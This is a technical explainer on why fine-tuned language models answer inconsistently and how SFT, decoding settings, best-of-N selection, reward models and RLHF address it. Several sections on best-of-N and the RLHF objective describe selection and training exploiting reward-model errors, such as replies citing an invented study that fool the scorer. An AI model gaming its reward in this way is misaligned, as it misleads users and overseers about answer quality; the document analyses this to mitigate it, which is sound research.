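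To check whether uneven training answers are the cause, a practitioner can grade a random sample of them by the same standard as the model's answers. If about 60% of both pass, the model may just be reproducing the quality of its training data. If 98% of the training answers pass but only 60% of the model's do, the failures have another cause.

### Nothing scores the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning computes its loss only on the example answers. The model generates no answers of its own during training, so nobody rates its typical mistakes below its typical successes.

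Suppose every example answer to the ibuprofen question contains the words "ibuprofen can raise blood pressure", and the model gives "raise" a probability of 0.9 at that point. The loss for this token is −log 0.9, or 0.105. If the other 0.1 goes to "increase", every reply is correct, but if it goes to "lower", one reply in ten states the opposite of the truth. The loss is the same in both cases, though more training on "raise" would shrink the 0.1.

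*Stable but Wrong* (2026) shows that a model's answers can get worse even as its training loss falls. The experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on GSM8K problems, with wrong answers attached to one subset by a fixed rule. The training loss fell and settled, but accuracy on that subset, judged by the original answers, declined. The same happened in a variant where the model's own final answers repeatedly updated the training signal. Training on the model's own answers therefore doesn't help unless something also separates the good answers from the bad. Because the wrong answers were deliberate, this is an extreme case of copying bad examples, and it doesn't show how much damage unscored mistakes do when the examples are sound.

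Zhang and Ranganath (2025) proved in *Preference learning made easy* that a lower SFT loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, even when the training data contains only answers that won a comparison. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's.

If a mistake recurs in the model's answers but never appears in the training examples, the model did not copy it from them. For example, two replies in ten might be a flat yes even though no annotator ever wrote one. Saving the model at several points in training and grading samples from each version also helps, because the loss on held-out examples can keep improving after the answers stop improving.

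### Training on other people's partial answers

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the example, even where it would have written something else. In use, it continues its own text. Once it has written something odd or wrong, it may have to continue from text unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and they worry that one mistake makes the next more likely. The position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model in this situation fails to recognise its error and keeps reasoning from it, and that SFT cannot remove the mismatch by giving every token equal weight.

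Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's mistakes make later mistakes more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which takes no planning and no outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

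The researchers then edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so length alone was no longer a problem, but planted errors still reduced their accuracy.

This is good evidence that some models get worse after their own mistakes. It is weaker evidence about SFT, because these models had gone through several stages of training and the errors were in earlier turns of a conversation, not earlier in the same answer. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when the whole history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have weakened the tendency to continue whatever is in the context.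 But these models also couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, and removing earlier history helped ordinary models too.

In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the one after SFT. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter student on answers from much larger teachers, then compared its next-token predictions when it continued its own text with those when it continued a teacher's. The two sets of predictions drifted further apart as the text grew longer. Exposure bias would produce this drift, but the drift does not by itself measure error, because two texts that develop differently call for different next words anyway.

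In the proposed remedy, the student writes until the teacher assigns a step too low a probability. The teacher then continues from the last sound step. The training text keeps the student's misstep and follows it with the correction, so that the student practises recovering from errors. This improved reasoning scores by a modest 3% or so on average.

Theory suggests that compounding may not be inevitable. In older analyses of imitation learning, the learner's shortfall against the expert could grow with the square of the number of steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, the shortfall need not grow with length. The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly, that it uses the same parameters at every step, and that the total score stays on a fixed scale. In a simulated walking task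 and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with length. Small experiments on generating text mostly showed the same pattern, though less clearly.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when the learner cannot represent the expert. Suppose the best model available has an error of ε², measured by a standard distance between distributions. Next-token training can then produce an error that grows roughly as ε² times the number of tokens, and in the worst case no other token-by-token loss avoids this kind of growth. They mention that a weak student of a powerful teacher may be unable to represent it, and the 4-billion-parameter model is such a student. A developer who fine-tunes a small model on long answers from a large one therefore has more reason to worry about compounding errors than one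 whose examples are well within the model's range.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous conference submission, raises a different doubt, about what recovery would mean for a language model. Robots can learn to steer back onto the road, but a language model cannot delete what it has written. It can write a correction, however, and the student's 3% gain came from training on texts that contain corrections.

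A practitioner can test for exposure bias by cutting off a failed answer just after its first mistake, then sampling many continuations with the mistake left in and many with it corrected. In a calculation, the practitioner also needs to mark each later step separately, by whether it follows correctly from the numbers before it. Otherwise the comparison only shows that a wrong number leads to a wrong total.

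### Errors multiply over steps

Long answers can fail often even if no mistake makes the next one more likely. In their work on LLaMA-2 7B, Li and colleagues proposed a simple model of this:

final accuracy = (accuracy per step)^s

where s is the number of steps in the solution. They took the number of steps for each GSM8K question from the benchmark's own worked solutions and fitted the formula to the model's average accuracy. The estimates below for accuracy per step are theirs, and the remaining columns follow from them.

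| Training examples | Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 78.9% | 49% | 15% |
| 120,000 | 89.7% | 72% | 42% |
| 960,000 | 94.2% | 84% | 62% |

Raising per-step accuracy by 15 percentage points quadruples accuracy on eight-step problems. If p is the accuracy per step, half the answers are right at a length of log 0.5 / log p steps. That length is 2.9 steps with the smallest training set and 11.6 with the largest.

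The same arithmetic applies to prose. If a reply about ibuprofen has to get five things right, and the model gets each right 90% of the time, the whole reply is good 59% of the time.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. If the last assumption holds, exposure bias after a mistake doesn't affect the score, because the answer is already wrong. Exposure bias does matter when the answer could have been good despite the mistake, or when clumsy but correct text makes a mistake more likely.

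The GSM8K data do not fully support the assumption that all steps are equal. When Li and colleagues fitted the curve to only the shorter problems, it predicted higher accuracy on the longer ones than the model achieved. They suspected that the training data contained too few long solutions. Raising the proportion of long solutions improved accuracy on complex problems and barely changed it on simple ones, which supports their explanation, although the overall gain was only 1.7 points. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, accuracy per turn declined even though every turn was equally hard, so differences in difficulty cannot fully explain the decline in every task.

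Larger models make fewer mistakes per step, but according to *LEAD* (2026), scale alone does not stop errors from accumulating over long sequences of simple steps.

A practitioner can check for this cause by grouping prompts by the number of steps they need and plotting the logarithm of accuracy against that number. Under the formula, the points lie on a straight line through the origin. If the line bends downwards, the model is doing worse on later steps than on earlier ones, either because longer problems have harder steps or because the earlier text interferes with later steps. Testing the model on single steps from the long problems, with everything before them correct, helps to distinguish these two explanations.

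### How much better SFT can repair

Imitation alone can make a model more consistent. Li and colleagues used only SFT, and with more examples LLaMA-2 7B's single-answer accuracy rose from 49.5% to 82.6% on GSM8K and from 7.9% to 40.6% on MATH. Since pass@256 barely changed, most of the gain was in consistency.

The gain came from the number of examples, not from any greater consistency in the new problems and solutions, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote. With 7,500 examples, training on real problems gave 50.2% accuracy on GSM8K, and training on synthetic ones gave 49.5%.

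This fits the two parts of the loss. A model trained on few examples imitates them poorly, and more examples reduce the KL divergence but don't improve the quality of what the model imitates. GSM8K is a favourable case because each question has one right answer and a strong model can supply almost unlimited correct solutions. If only 60% of the examples are good, adding more like them would bring the model's share of good answers closer to 60%, but not above it.

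Filtering changes which examples the model learns from. One method is to draw two answers from the model, have a judge pick the better one, and fine-tune on the winners. If the judge were perfect and the model copied the winners perfectly, the 60/30/10 mixture would change as follows:

| Training answers | Good | Mediocre | Poor | Ten draws all good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.6% |
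| Better of two | 84% | 15% | 1% | 17% |
| Best of four | 97% | 3% | 0.01% | 77% |

Filtering also supplies the missing feedback on the model's typical mistakes, because the candidates are its own answers. Zhang and Ranganath showed that after SFT on the better of two answers, the new model's win rate over the original is 0.5 plus twice the variance, across answers, of the chance of beating a random answer from the original model. In the example, the win rate is 62.6%. If all the answers are of equal quality, the variance is zero and filtering gains nothing, so the method depends on the unevenness it removes. Stricter filters can gain more. In tests on Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuning on preferred answers performed about as well as this theory predicted.

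A developer can also give tokens different weights in the loss instead of discarding whole answers. One recent family of methods favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, on the theory that forcing it towards very unlikely ones distorts what it learned in pretraining. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in taking these weights from the model as it trains. Tokens that start out likely get larger weights, which makes them likelier and increases their weights again, while other tokens have less and less influence. PriFT takes the weights from a frozen copy of the model from before SFT. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this change alone raised pass@16 by 14.76 points. Compared with the strongest earlier method, PriFT improved average accuracy by 3.97 points and pass@16 by 8.75. Average accuracy therefore rose less than the share of problems solved at least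 once in 16 attempts, so the method is only a partial remedy for inconsistency. Favouring likely tokens can also suppress facts that the model needs to learn, so the researchers designed a second version for specialised subjects.

Other work pushes in nearly the opposite direction. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of variety after SFT to two things: the model neglects rare patterns in the examples and forgets some of what it knew before. Their loss function gives extra weight to example tokens that the model still underrates and discourages overconfidence. Across several model families it increased variety while keeping quality high. But a varied model is not necessarily a consistent one. If the rare patterns include careless answers, learning them more faithfully makes matters worse. (SFT can also narrow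 a model's answers sharply, so it does not always leave too much variety.)

Variety may help later, when further training has more kinds of answers to select from. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) encouraged variety only at tokens where several continuations were reasonable. After reinforcement learning, average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks were higher than with ordinary SFT, by 2.06 points for one model and 1.20 for another.

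Changing the data may achieve as much as changing the loss. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that unmodified SFT generalises well if the prompts are varied and the examples show their reasoning. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making a dataset more diverse and found that varied wording in the answers correlated more closely with performance than varied instructions did. Strict filtering can preserve this variety, since good answers can differ widely in wording. A developer whose examples fail the grading check would do well to fix them before trying a new loss function, because every weighting scheme described here still trains the model towards the answers in the dataset.

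## Getting better answers without retraining: decoding and selection

When good answers are already among a model's samples, the easiest remedy is to leave the model unchanged and change how the software samples an answer, or which of several answers it returns. Changing a decoding setting requires no extra compute per answer. Sampling several answers and choosing one multiplies the compute but can help far more.

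### Temperature and truncation

Lowering the temperature sharpens the token probabilities. At 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

Lowering the temperature helps when the most likely token is the right one. If a model follows "ibuprofen can" with "raise" 90% of the time and "lower" 10% of the time, reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the error rate from 10% to 1.2%. If the model instead chose "lower" 60% of the time, the same change would increase the error rate from 60% to 69%.

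Top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, removes the rest altogether, and rescales the probabilities that are left. With p = 0.9, the tokens at 0.6 and 0.3 remain and become 0.67 and 0.33. Truncation is most useful against the thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely. If 1% of the probability at every step lies on tokens that would spoil the answer, a 300-token answer avoids them all only 5% of the time. However, top-p can leave a likely mistake in place, as at p = 0.95, where "lower" keeps its full 10%.

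Both settings reduce variety, so they can work against the selection methods below. As the temperature approaches zero the candidates become identical, and there is nothing to choose between. (Models that have been through preference training also tend to respond less to these settings, because their distributions are already narrow.)

### Why the most probable answer is hard to find and may not be good

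Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, but this doesn't always produce the most likely answer overall. Suppose an answer can open with "Yes" (probability 0.6) or "Check" (0.4). The best continuation has a probability of 0.4 after "Yes" and 0.9 after "Check". Greedy decoding opens with "Yes" and produces an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, even though the best answer that opens with "Check" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

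Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the most likely answer if that answer has a probability above one half. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can exceed one half only if every token's probability does, which makes each token the most likely at its step. Long answers rarely have a probability that high, since even at 0.99 per token, a 200-token answer has a probability of only 0.13. In the worst case, finding the most likely answer is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance, although computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

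A model's most likely answer may be a bad one. Suppose 60% of its replies to a question about ibuprofen are good, spread evenly over a thousand wordings, while 20% are the single word "Yes". Each good reply then has a probability of 0.06%, so "Yes" is by far the most probable reply. Always choosing the most probable reply would therefore never give a good answer, even though sampling gives one 60% of the time.

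### Majority voting

Majority voting samples several solutions, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one. This adds up the probability of solutions that are worded differently but reach the same answer.

If a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 samples is right 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 15% of the time, and more samples push that towards zero, so voting makes the answers more consistent but less accurate.

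The right answer can win a vote without a majority. If it has a 30% share and seven wrong answers have 10% each, it will win almost every large vote, but it will lose with 40% if a single wrong answer has 45%. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the error from voting shrinks roughly exponentially when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

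This condition holds often enough to make voting a strong method. Huang and colleagues tested it with 50 samples on seven models and six sets of reasoning and science questions, and it beat greedy decoding in 40 of the 42 combinations. But all of these questions have a number, a letter or a yes-or-no as the final answer. Two replies about ibuprofen have no such short answer to compare, so someone would first have to decide which replies count as the same.

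### Best-of-N with a perfect selector

Best-of-N draws N answers, scores each one and returns the highest scorer. If every answer is either good or bad and the scorer never errs, the user gets a good answer with probability pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single draw is good. With p = 0.6 and eight draws, this is 99.9%. The chance that ten users in a row all get a good answer is then 99%, compared with 0.6% for single draws.

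When quality is a matter of degree, as it often is, a natural measure is the win rate, the chance that the selected answer beats a fresh draw from the same model. The N candidates and the fresh draw all come from the same distribution, so each of these N + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. The fresh draw is best with probability 1/(N + 1), and otherwise the selected answer wins, so the win rate is N/(N + 1).

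Selecting the best of N sampled answers also shifts the distribution of answers away from the original model's. The KL divergence between the two distributions is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N.

| N | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Highest win rate possible at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 | 0.804 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 | 0.941 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 | 0.985 |

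### Why best-of-N is nearly optimal

The last column of the table follows from a proof by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They asked how high a win rate any method could reach while moving a given distance from the original model. A smaller distance is better because it leaves less room for unwanted changes, such as in length or style.

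For each answer, let u be the share of the original model's answers that score lower. If scores are continuous, the original model produces every value of u between 0 and 1 equally often. A method that favours higher scores replaces this flat distribution with some other density g(u), and both quantities of interest depend only on g:

win rate = ∫ u g(u) du

KL divergence = ∫ g(u) ln g(u) du

Now take the density h(u) = e^(cu)/Z, where c is a positive constant and Z makes the total equal one. Substituting it gives an identity that holds for every g:

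c × (win rate of g) − (KL divergence of g from the original) = ln Z − (KL divergence of g from h)

Because ln Z is fixed and a KL divergence is never negative, the left side is largest when g = h. So no other density with the same divergence from the original as h can have a higher win rate. Varying c gives the best achievable trade-off between win rate and divergence.

Best-of-N has the density N u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 draws must all score below the chosen one. Putting this into the two integrals gives the table's win rate of N/(N + 1) and divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N. This curve differs from the exponential but gives nearly the same win rate at equal divergence. The gap is largest at N = 2, at 0.9 percentage points, and soon becomes negligible as N grows.

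The proof assumes that no two answers tie. Gui and colleagues show that the error from this assumption is small when a model has many possible answers, each improbable and each with its own score. Pass-or-fail grading breaks the assumption because many answers get the same score. If each answer passes with probability p = 0.6 and N = 4, the selected answer passes 97% of the time. Its win rate against a new draw is only 0.69 instead of 0.80, counting ties as half, because most new draws pass too. The divergence is 0.40 nats, also lower than the formula gives, so the formula is an upper limit.

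The proof also assumes that the scorer ranks answers exactly as the final judge would. A win rate measures only relative quality, so even if every answer a model writes is dangerous, best-of-16 still beats a single draw 94% of the time.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of unwanted change. In experiments with Pythia-2.8B, best-of-8 reached a high win rate with little effect on answer length, whereas DPO models with comparable win rates wrote answers up to nearly twice as long. Estimates of KL divergence poorly reflected these differences in length.

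### What an imperfect reward model does

A real scorer makes mistakes, and because best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, it favours answers whose scores are too high. Suppose 60% of replies about ibuprofen are good and 39% are bad replies that the reward model correctly scores below the good ones. The remaining 1% cite an invented study so convincingly that the reward model ranks them above everything else. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the N samples include at least one good reply and none that cite the invented study, which has a probability of 0.99^N − 0.39^N.

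| N | Perfect scorer | Scorer fooled by 1% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |
| 16 | 100% | 85% |
| 64 | 100% | 53% |
| 256 | 100% | 8% |

This reward model would do extremely well on an ordinary test, since it scores the good reply higher in 97.5% of pairs of one good and one bad reply. But average accuracy on pairs is a poor measure of how well it scores the few top-ranked answers, and selection with a large N picks from those.

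Yano and colleagues generalise this into a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and those of incorrect answers one with m₂ and s₂. The highest of n draws lies roughly at the mean plus s√(2 ln n). For small n the means decide the contest, and for large n the standard deviations do. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy rises at first and later falls. The incorrect side catches up at about

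n* = exp( (m₁ − m₂)² / (2(s₂ − s₁)²) )

The value of n* is very sensitive to the spread of the scores. With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, n* is 23. Reducing the 1.4 to 1.3 raises n* to 259. Because n* marks where the two maxima meet, it is only a rough guide to the best N.

As the number of draws N grows, accuracy can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. It rises from one draw to two if the scorer scores the correct answer higher in more than half of the pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, and falls if it does so in fewer than half. The eventual direction depends on the tails of the score distributions. Even when accuracy keeps rising towards 100%, the remaining error shrinks only as a power of N if scores are normally distributed, whereas it shrinks exponentially with a perfect selector.

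To see which case is typical, Yano and colleagues used six public reward models to score 10,000 existing answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, which is the pattern that leads to a rise and then a fall. This helps explain why, as reported earlier, a hundredfold increase in samples barely improved the answers that reward models selected.

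Noisy training data is one source of such errors. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Best-of-N got worse once N exceeded 16.

Theory gives a similar picture without assuming normal scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

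shortfall ≤ C/N + ε√N

C is larger when the original model rarely produces the answers that the ideal model would give, and ε is the typical error of the reward model on the original model's answers. Going from 16 draws to 64 cuts the first term to a quarter and doubles the second. The best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the reward model's error raises the best N by a factor of about 1.6. The researchers also construct cases in which the loss grows with √N. In their tests on GSM8K, accuracy rose and then fell for several models as N increased.

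They conclude that best-of-N is suboptimal in general and propose a replacement that limits how strongly a high score can favour a rare answer, with a guarantee that does not weaken as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute that best-of-N is suboptimal in general. If the aim is a high win rate, and the reward model's error is measured as the share of pairs it ranks wrongly, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal. They also point out that in the earlier experiments, tuned best-of-N mostly matched or beat the more complicated method. Both groups agree that too large an N can lead to exploitation of the reward model's errors, and Sriraman and Block propose a variant of best-of-N to prevent this.

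The disagreement is about what to measure. A win rate counts a slightly clumsy reply and a dangerous one as the same loss. That may be acceptable for choosing between summaries, but average quality is a better guide for advice about medicines, because a dangerous reply can lower the average more than a clumsy one.

Simpler safeguards also exist. Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, favoring higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, find that this helps most when the reward model is poor. Ichihara and colleagues adjusted scores for length and matched or beat earlier corrected versions of best-of-N. Yano and colleagues estimate n* from the scores as they arrive and stop drawing once they pass it. With one reward model that was especially easy to exploit, this improved accuracy on problems where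 extra draws did harm, and it saved computation. It did not improve accuracy where extra draws helped.

Developers still need to check the results with any of these methods. They can have people grade the selected answers to held-out prompts at several values of N, and stop increasing N when the grades stop improving. The reward model's scores can't be used for this because they rise with N whether or not the answers get better.

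### The model's own probabilities as the scorer

A developer without a reward model can score each answer by the probability the model assigns to it. This adds no outside information. It relies on the model assigning higher probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones, which Huang and colleagues found was usually the case on the mathematics questions they examined.

They drew 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and kept the most probable. This beat a single random draw in all 42 combinations of model and task, but it beat greedy decoding in only 24. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 draws. The table shows five of the combinations, with accuracies calculated from the paper's greedy scores and percentage changes.

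| Model and task | Greedy | Most probable of 50 | Most probable per token | Majority vote | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 23% | 29% | 30% | 40% | 82% |
| Phi3.5-Mini, MATH | 68% | 74% | 68% | 81% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 70% | 62% | 71% | 83% | 97% |
| Phi3-Small, yes-or-no logic | 59% | 55% | 57% | 51% | 90% |
| Llama3.2-3B, college physics | 15% | 33% | 26% | 29% | 100% |

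GPT-3.5 got worse on GSM8K because the score is higher for short answers, which leave out the reasoning. Every extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. An answer of 300 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a log-probability of −31.6, while a five-token answer at 0.5 each has −3.5, even though the model gave each of its tokens a much lower probability. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the longer answer the higher score, −0.11 against −0.69. In the experiments, this correction beat greedy decoding in 32 combinations.

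Llama's physics result looks like the greatest success but is the least meaningful, because its scores were close to chance. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Greedy decoding scored below that, and selection raised the score only slightly above it. Huang and colleagues note that a weak model's probabilities are a poor signal. This is a serious limitation because weak models most need help.

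Voting did better than either probability score in most cases. For answers that can't be put to a vote, the per-token score takes little compute and can be tried first, but the ibuprofen example shows the danger of selecting a flat yes when the model assigns it a high probability.

### What selection costs, and when to retrain

Best-of-N generates and scores N answers for every question. Running the draws in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that extra draws bring diminishing returns. Going from 4 to 16 draws adds 14 points to the ideal win rate, while going from 16 to 64 adds only 4 more, though each step quadruples the compute.

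Retraining costs a lot once and little afterwards. If each draw costs g and training costs T, a retrained model that matches best-of-N with a single draw becomes cheaper after

T / ((N − 1) × g) requests

At a fifth of a cent per draw and N = 16, selection adds three cents to each request. A $30,000 training run that replaces it would therefore pay for itself after a million requests, or sooner if scoring costs are included. This assumes that the retrained model matches the selected answers, but training a model on its own selected answers often captures only part of the gain.

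Selection has practical advantages at smaller volumes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it needs no further training of the language model and works with almost any model. Ichihara and colleagues add that when people's preferences change, the developer has to update only the reward model. That can still take a lot of computation, since training a high-quality reward model takes about as much as training a base model, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). Where unit tests or a proof checker can score the answers, the developer does not need to train a reward model, and most of the risk from large N disappears.

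Selection becomes impractical when good answers are very rare. If each draw has a probability p = 0.005 of being good, even a perfect selector needs 598 draws for a 95% chance of finding a good answer, compared with four draws at p = 0.6. A developer with few requests, a trustworthy checker and a reasonably high p has little reason to retrain. Training the model to prefer better answers makes sense when it must answer millions of requests by the same stable standard, or reply immediately on limited hardware.

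## Training on the model's own scored answers with RLHF

Best-of-N generates extra answers for every request. RLHF generates them during training instead and, unlike SFT, penalizes the model's own bad answers. If the training works, a user can get an answer from one sample that is as good as the best of several samples before.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The procedure starts from the SFT model and has four steps:

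1. Sample two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. Ask people which answer they prefer.
3. Train a reward model to predict their choices.
4. Train the language model to write answers that score highly, without letting it stray too far from the SFT model.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. Most developers assume that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

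P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of one point means people prefer the answer 73% of the time, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

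*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes the process in unusual detail. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, received answers from two versions of the model, chose one and recorded how much better it was. The team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. Each began as a copy of the chat model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a score. The team started from the chat model because a reward model with less knowledge might have given high scores to the chat model's hallucinations.

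The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on its own test set. Guessing would score 50%.

| Annotators' rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

These reward models were good at detecting blatant failures but could barely rank two similar answers. Such scores are enough to remove the worst answers, which matters most for consistency, but they give little guidance on making a decent answer excellent.

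### Why judging can be easier than writing

The case for RLHF rests partly on the claim that people judge answers more consistently than they write them. Touvron and colleagues add that people can recognise an answer better than any they could have written. When raters evaluated the finished models, their agreement was 0.70 to 0.95 on safety, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.37 to 0.55 on helpfulness. Agreement was lowest when the two models being compared were about equally good. These figures don't measure how much annotators' writing varies, so the claim that people judge more consistently than they write is plausible but unproven.

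Language models also tend to judge better than they write, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They repeatedly tested whether each model could state a fact and whether it could tell the true version from a false one. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to state the original ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

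A model can also judge answers too leniently. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A judge built from such a model could approve outdated medical advice.

Small models may not have a useful gap. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that almost no method of self-checking helped Llama-2 7B, although the model answered a fair share of questions correctly. This is the same base model that, after fine-tuning, solved 97.7% of grade-school problems at least once in 256 tries. A model can therefore produce good answers and still need an outside judge to identify them.

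*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that models able to judge a proposed answer still leave out valid ones when asked to list every acceptable answer. An automatic reward that relies on such a list would penalise valid answers missing from it.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests whether the gap explains why RLHF often beats training directly on the comparisons. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the paper proves that under ideal conditions the two approaches give equally good models. In the paper's experiments, however, using a reward model worked better. Pythia-1.4B was trained to summarise posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with human-written ones. Training the SFT model directly on the comparisons with DPO raised its win rate from 26.2% to 49.7%, and a second pass over the data raised it to 52.2%.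 The other approach started from the same SFT model, trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to score 25 summaries per post, and applied DPO to the best and worst of them. This raised the win rate to 56.1%.

The proposed explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so a model learns judging better from the same number of comparisons. If so, the advantage of using a reward model should disappear when the two tasks are equally hard. Adding a reward-model stage improved on direct training by only 1.3 points for two-word summaries, compared with 9.6 points for ordinary ones. It brought no improvement when the reward was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, a case where judging is as hard as writing. Both results fit the explanation, although two-word summaries also leave any method less room to improve.

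### Fine-tuning on the best of K samples

The simplest version of RLHF needs no reinforcement learning algorithm. The model generates K answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model is fine-tuned on the selected answers with SFT. Touvron and colleagues used only this method for the first four RLHF versions of Llama 2. They generated candidate answers only with the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on its selected answers, so the smaller models' gains came partly from imitating a stronger model.

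To estimate how much the method could gain, the team drew up to 100 answers per prompt and plotted the highest and the median reward. As the number of samples grew, the highest reward kept rising while the median stayed level. The gap between them is the potential gain from training on the best answer.

This distance also measures how much the scores vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 answers is about 1.5 standard deviations above the median, and the best of 100 is about 2.5. The distance tends to overestimate the gain from fine-tuning, because the selected answers are often overrated and the fine-tuned model copies them imperfectly.

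Repeated rounds of RLHF can also make a model lose abilities. The third RLHF version of Llama 2 trained only on answers from the second, and the team found by reading its poems that it had become worse at rhyming. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed the problem.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model so that a single draw imitates the best of N. Fine-tuning on the winners penalises the model for making answers that best-of-N would give too unlikely, which can leave its distribution too broad. Penalising it instead for giving answers that best-of-N would rarely give can make the distribution too narrow. BOND combines the two penalties.

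BOND also avoids the computation that a large N requires by working in small steps. Choosing the better of two answers from a model that already imitates best-of-2 is equivalent to best-of-4, and another round gives best-of-8. If 10% of the original answers are good, four rounds with a perfect scorer and perfect imitation would raise the share to 19%, 34%, 57% and 81%. In Sessa and colleagues' experiment on summarising news articles, the reward levelled off with N fixed at 4, 8 or 16 but kept rising with repeated small steps.

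### The RLHF objective and its optimum

RLHF usually maximises an objective that weighs reward against distance from the starting point:

J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model (usually the SFT model), and β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the KL penalty, the model may exploit the reward model's errors. In practice, the reward usually comes once, at the end of an answer, while the penalty applies to each token according to how much more probable it is under π than under π_ref.

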